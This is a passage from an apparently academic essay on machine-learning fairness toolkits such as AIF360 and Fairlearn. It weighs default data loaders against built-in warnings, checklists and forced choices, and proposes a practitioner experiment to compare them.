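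These critics want changes that can conflict. Fitting a toolkit smoothly into existing work also makes it easier to use without thinking, but making users stop and consult others may drive away those who look for the fastest solution. Deng and colleagues recognise this conflict and want toolkits to be quick to start using, but not so quick that they encourage irresponsible use.

### What speaks for defaults

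Without a default, teams often do no fairness check at all. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, few organisations had a process for fairness, and respondents were almost evenly split on whether their employer would provide enough time and resources to address a concern. A developer can run AIF360's example on a company's data in an afternoon and find a large disparity that nobody had looked for, even if the metric's grouping is debatable.

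Defaults also prevent mistakes. Someone who loads the Adult data by hand can easily mislabel the high earners in the test file, an error that AIF360's loader avoids. The analysis of police force shows what can go wrong when users have to supply the label and do the arithmetic themselves. Because many people use the same loader, anyone who finds an error in its code can report it once for all of them.

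Two studies can be compared directly if they use the same version of the same loader with its default settings. This benefit is limited in practice, since Simson and colleagues found that papers on the same dataset often prepare it differently. A flaw in a shared default also affects every study that uses it.

Fairlearn's developers address the critics' concerns in its user guide, which describes the five traps and warns against treating fairness as a purely technical problem. But users may not read this guidance. In the think-aloud study, one participant went straight to Fairlearn's "Quickstart" page, and two others looked first for a notebook to follow. Advice on a separate page from the code will mainly reach users who were already inclined to look for it.

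### Whether warnings or forced choices would help

Deng and colleagues propose building the advice into the toolkits. A toolkit could warn a user who deletes a protected attribute and assumes that this makes the model fair, or it could include a checklist. They point to medicine and aviation, where checklists support difficult tasks. They did not test either idea on toolkit users.

Neither of the other two studies of practitioners tested a warning, a prompt or a forced choice. The comparison by Balayn and colleagues comes closest, because some participants did a task before and after learning about a toolkit. It suggests that showing people a method makes them more likely to use it but doesn't change their thinking about matters outside it. If the same holds for warnings, a message about deleted attributes might stop people from deleting them but not lead anyone to question the label.

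Research on datasheets, documents that describe how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for, gives some support for written prompts. Boyd (2021) found that datasheets helped engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. A short note beside the MEPS loader explaining the racial grouping and the visit count might help in the same way, though engineers who notice a problem may still not build a different model.

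Checklists also have a portability problem. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work. They say general-purpose resources for responsible AI can be too detached from a particular use to help. For example, a team can easily tick "Have you chosen a suitable metric?" without working out which patients would lose a place in its programme if the label is wrong.

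AIF360's first mock-ups are the only trial of forced choices in this literature, and visitors found the choices overwhelming. Bellamy and colleagues give no figures, and they do not report whether the visitors chose badly or whether a short explanation beside each choice would have helped. The visitors were also only exploring a demonstration, with no decision of their own at stake. An insurer's staff, who know what the care programme is for, may be better placed to choose.

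Researchers could run a proper, inexpensive test by giving two groups of practitioners the same description of a care programme and the same survey data. One group would use AIF360's loader as it is. The other would use a version that loads the data only after the user has typed in who benefits from a positive label, which groups to compare and why. Researchers would then measure how many people in each group chose a label and comparison groups that suited the programme. Counting completed boxes would not be enough, because a hurried user can paste in the tutorial's answers.
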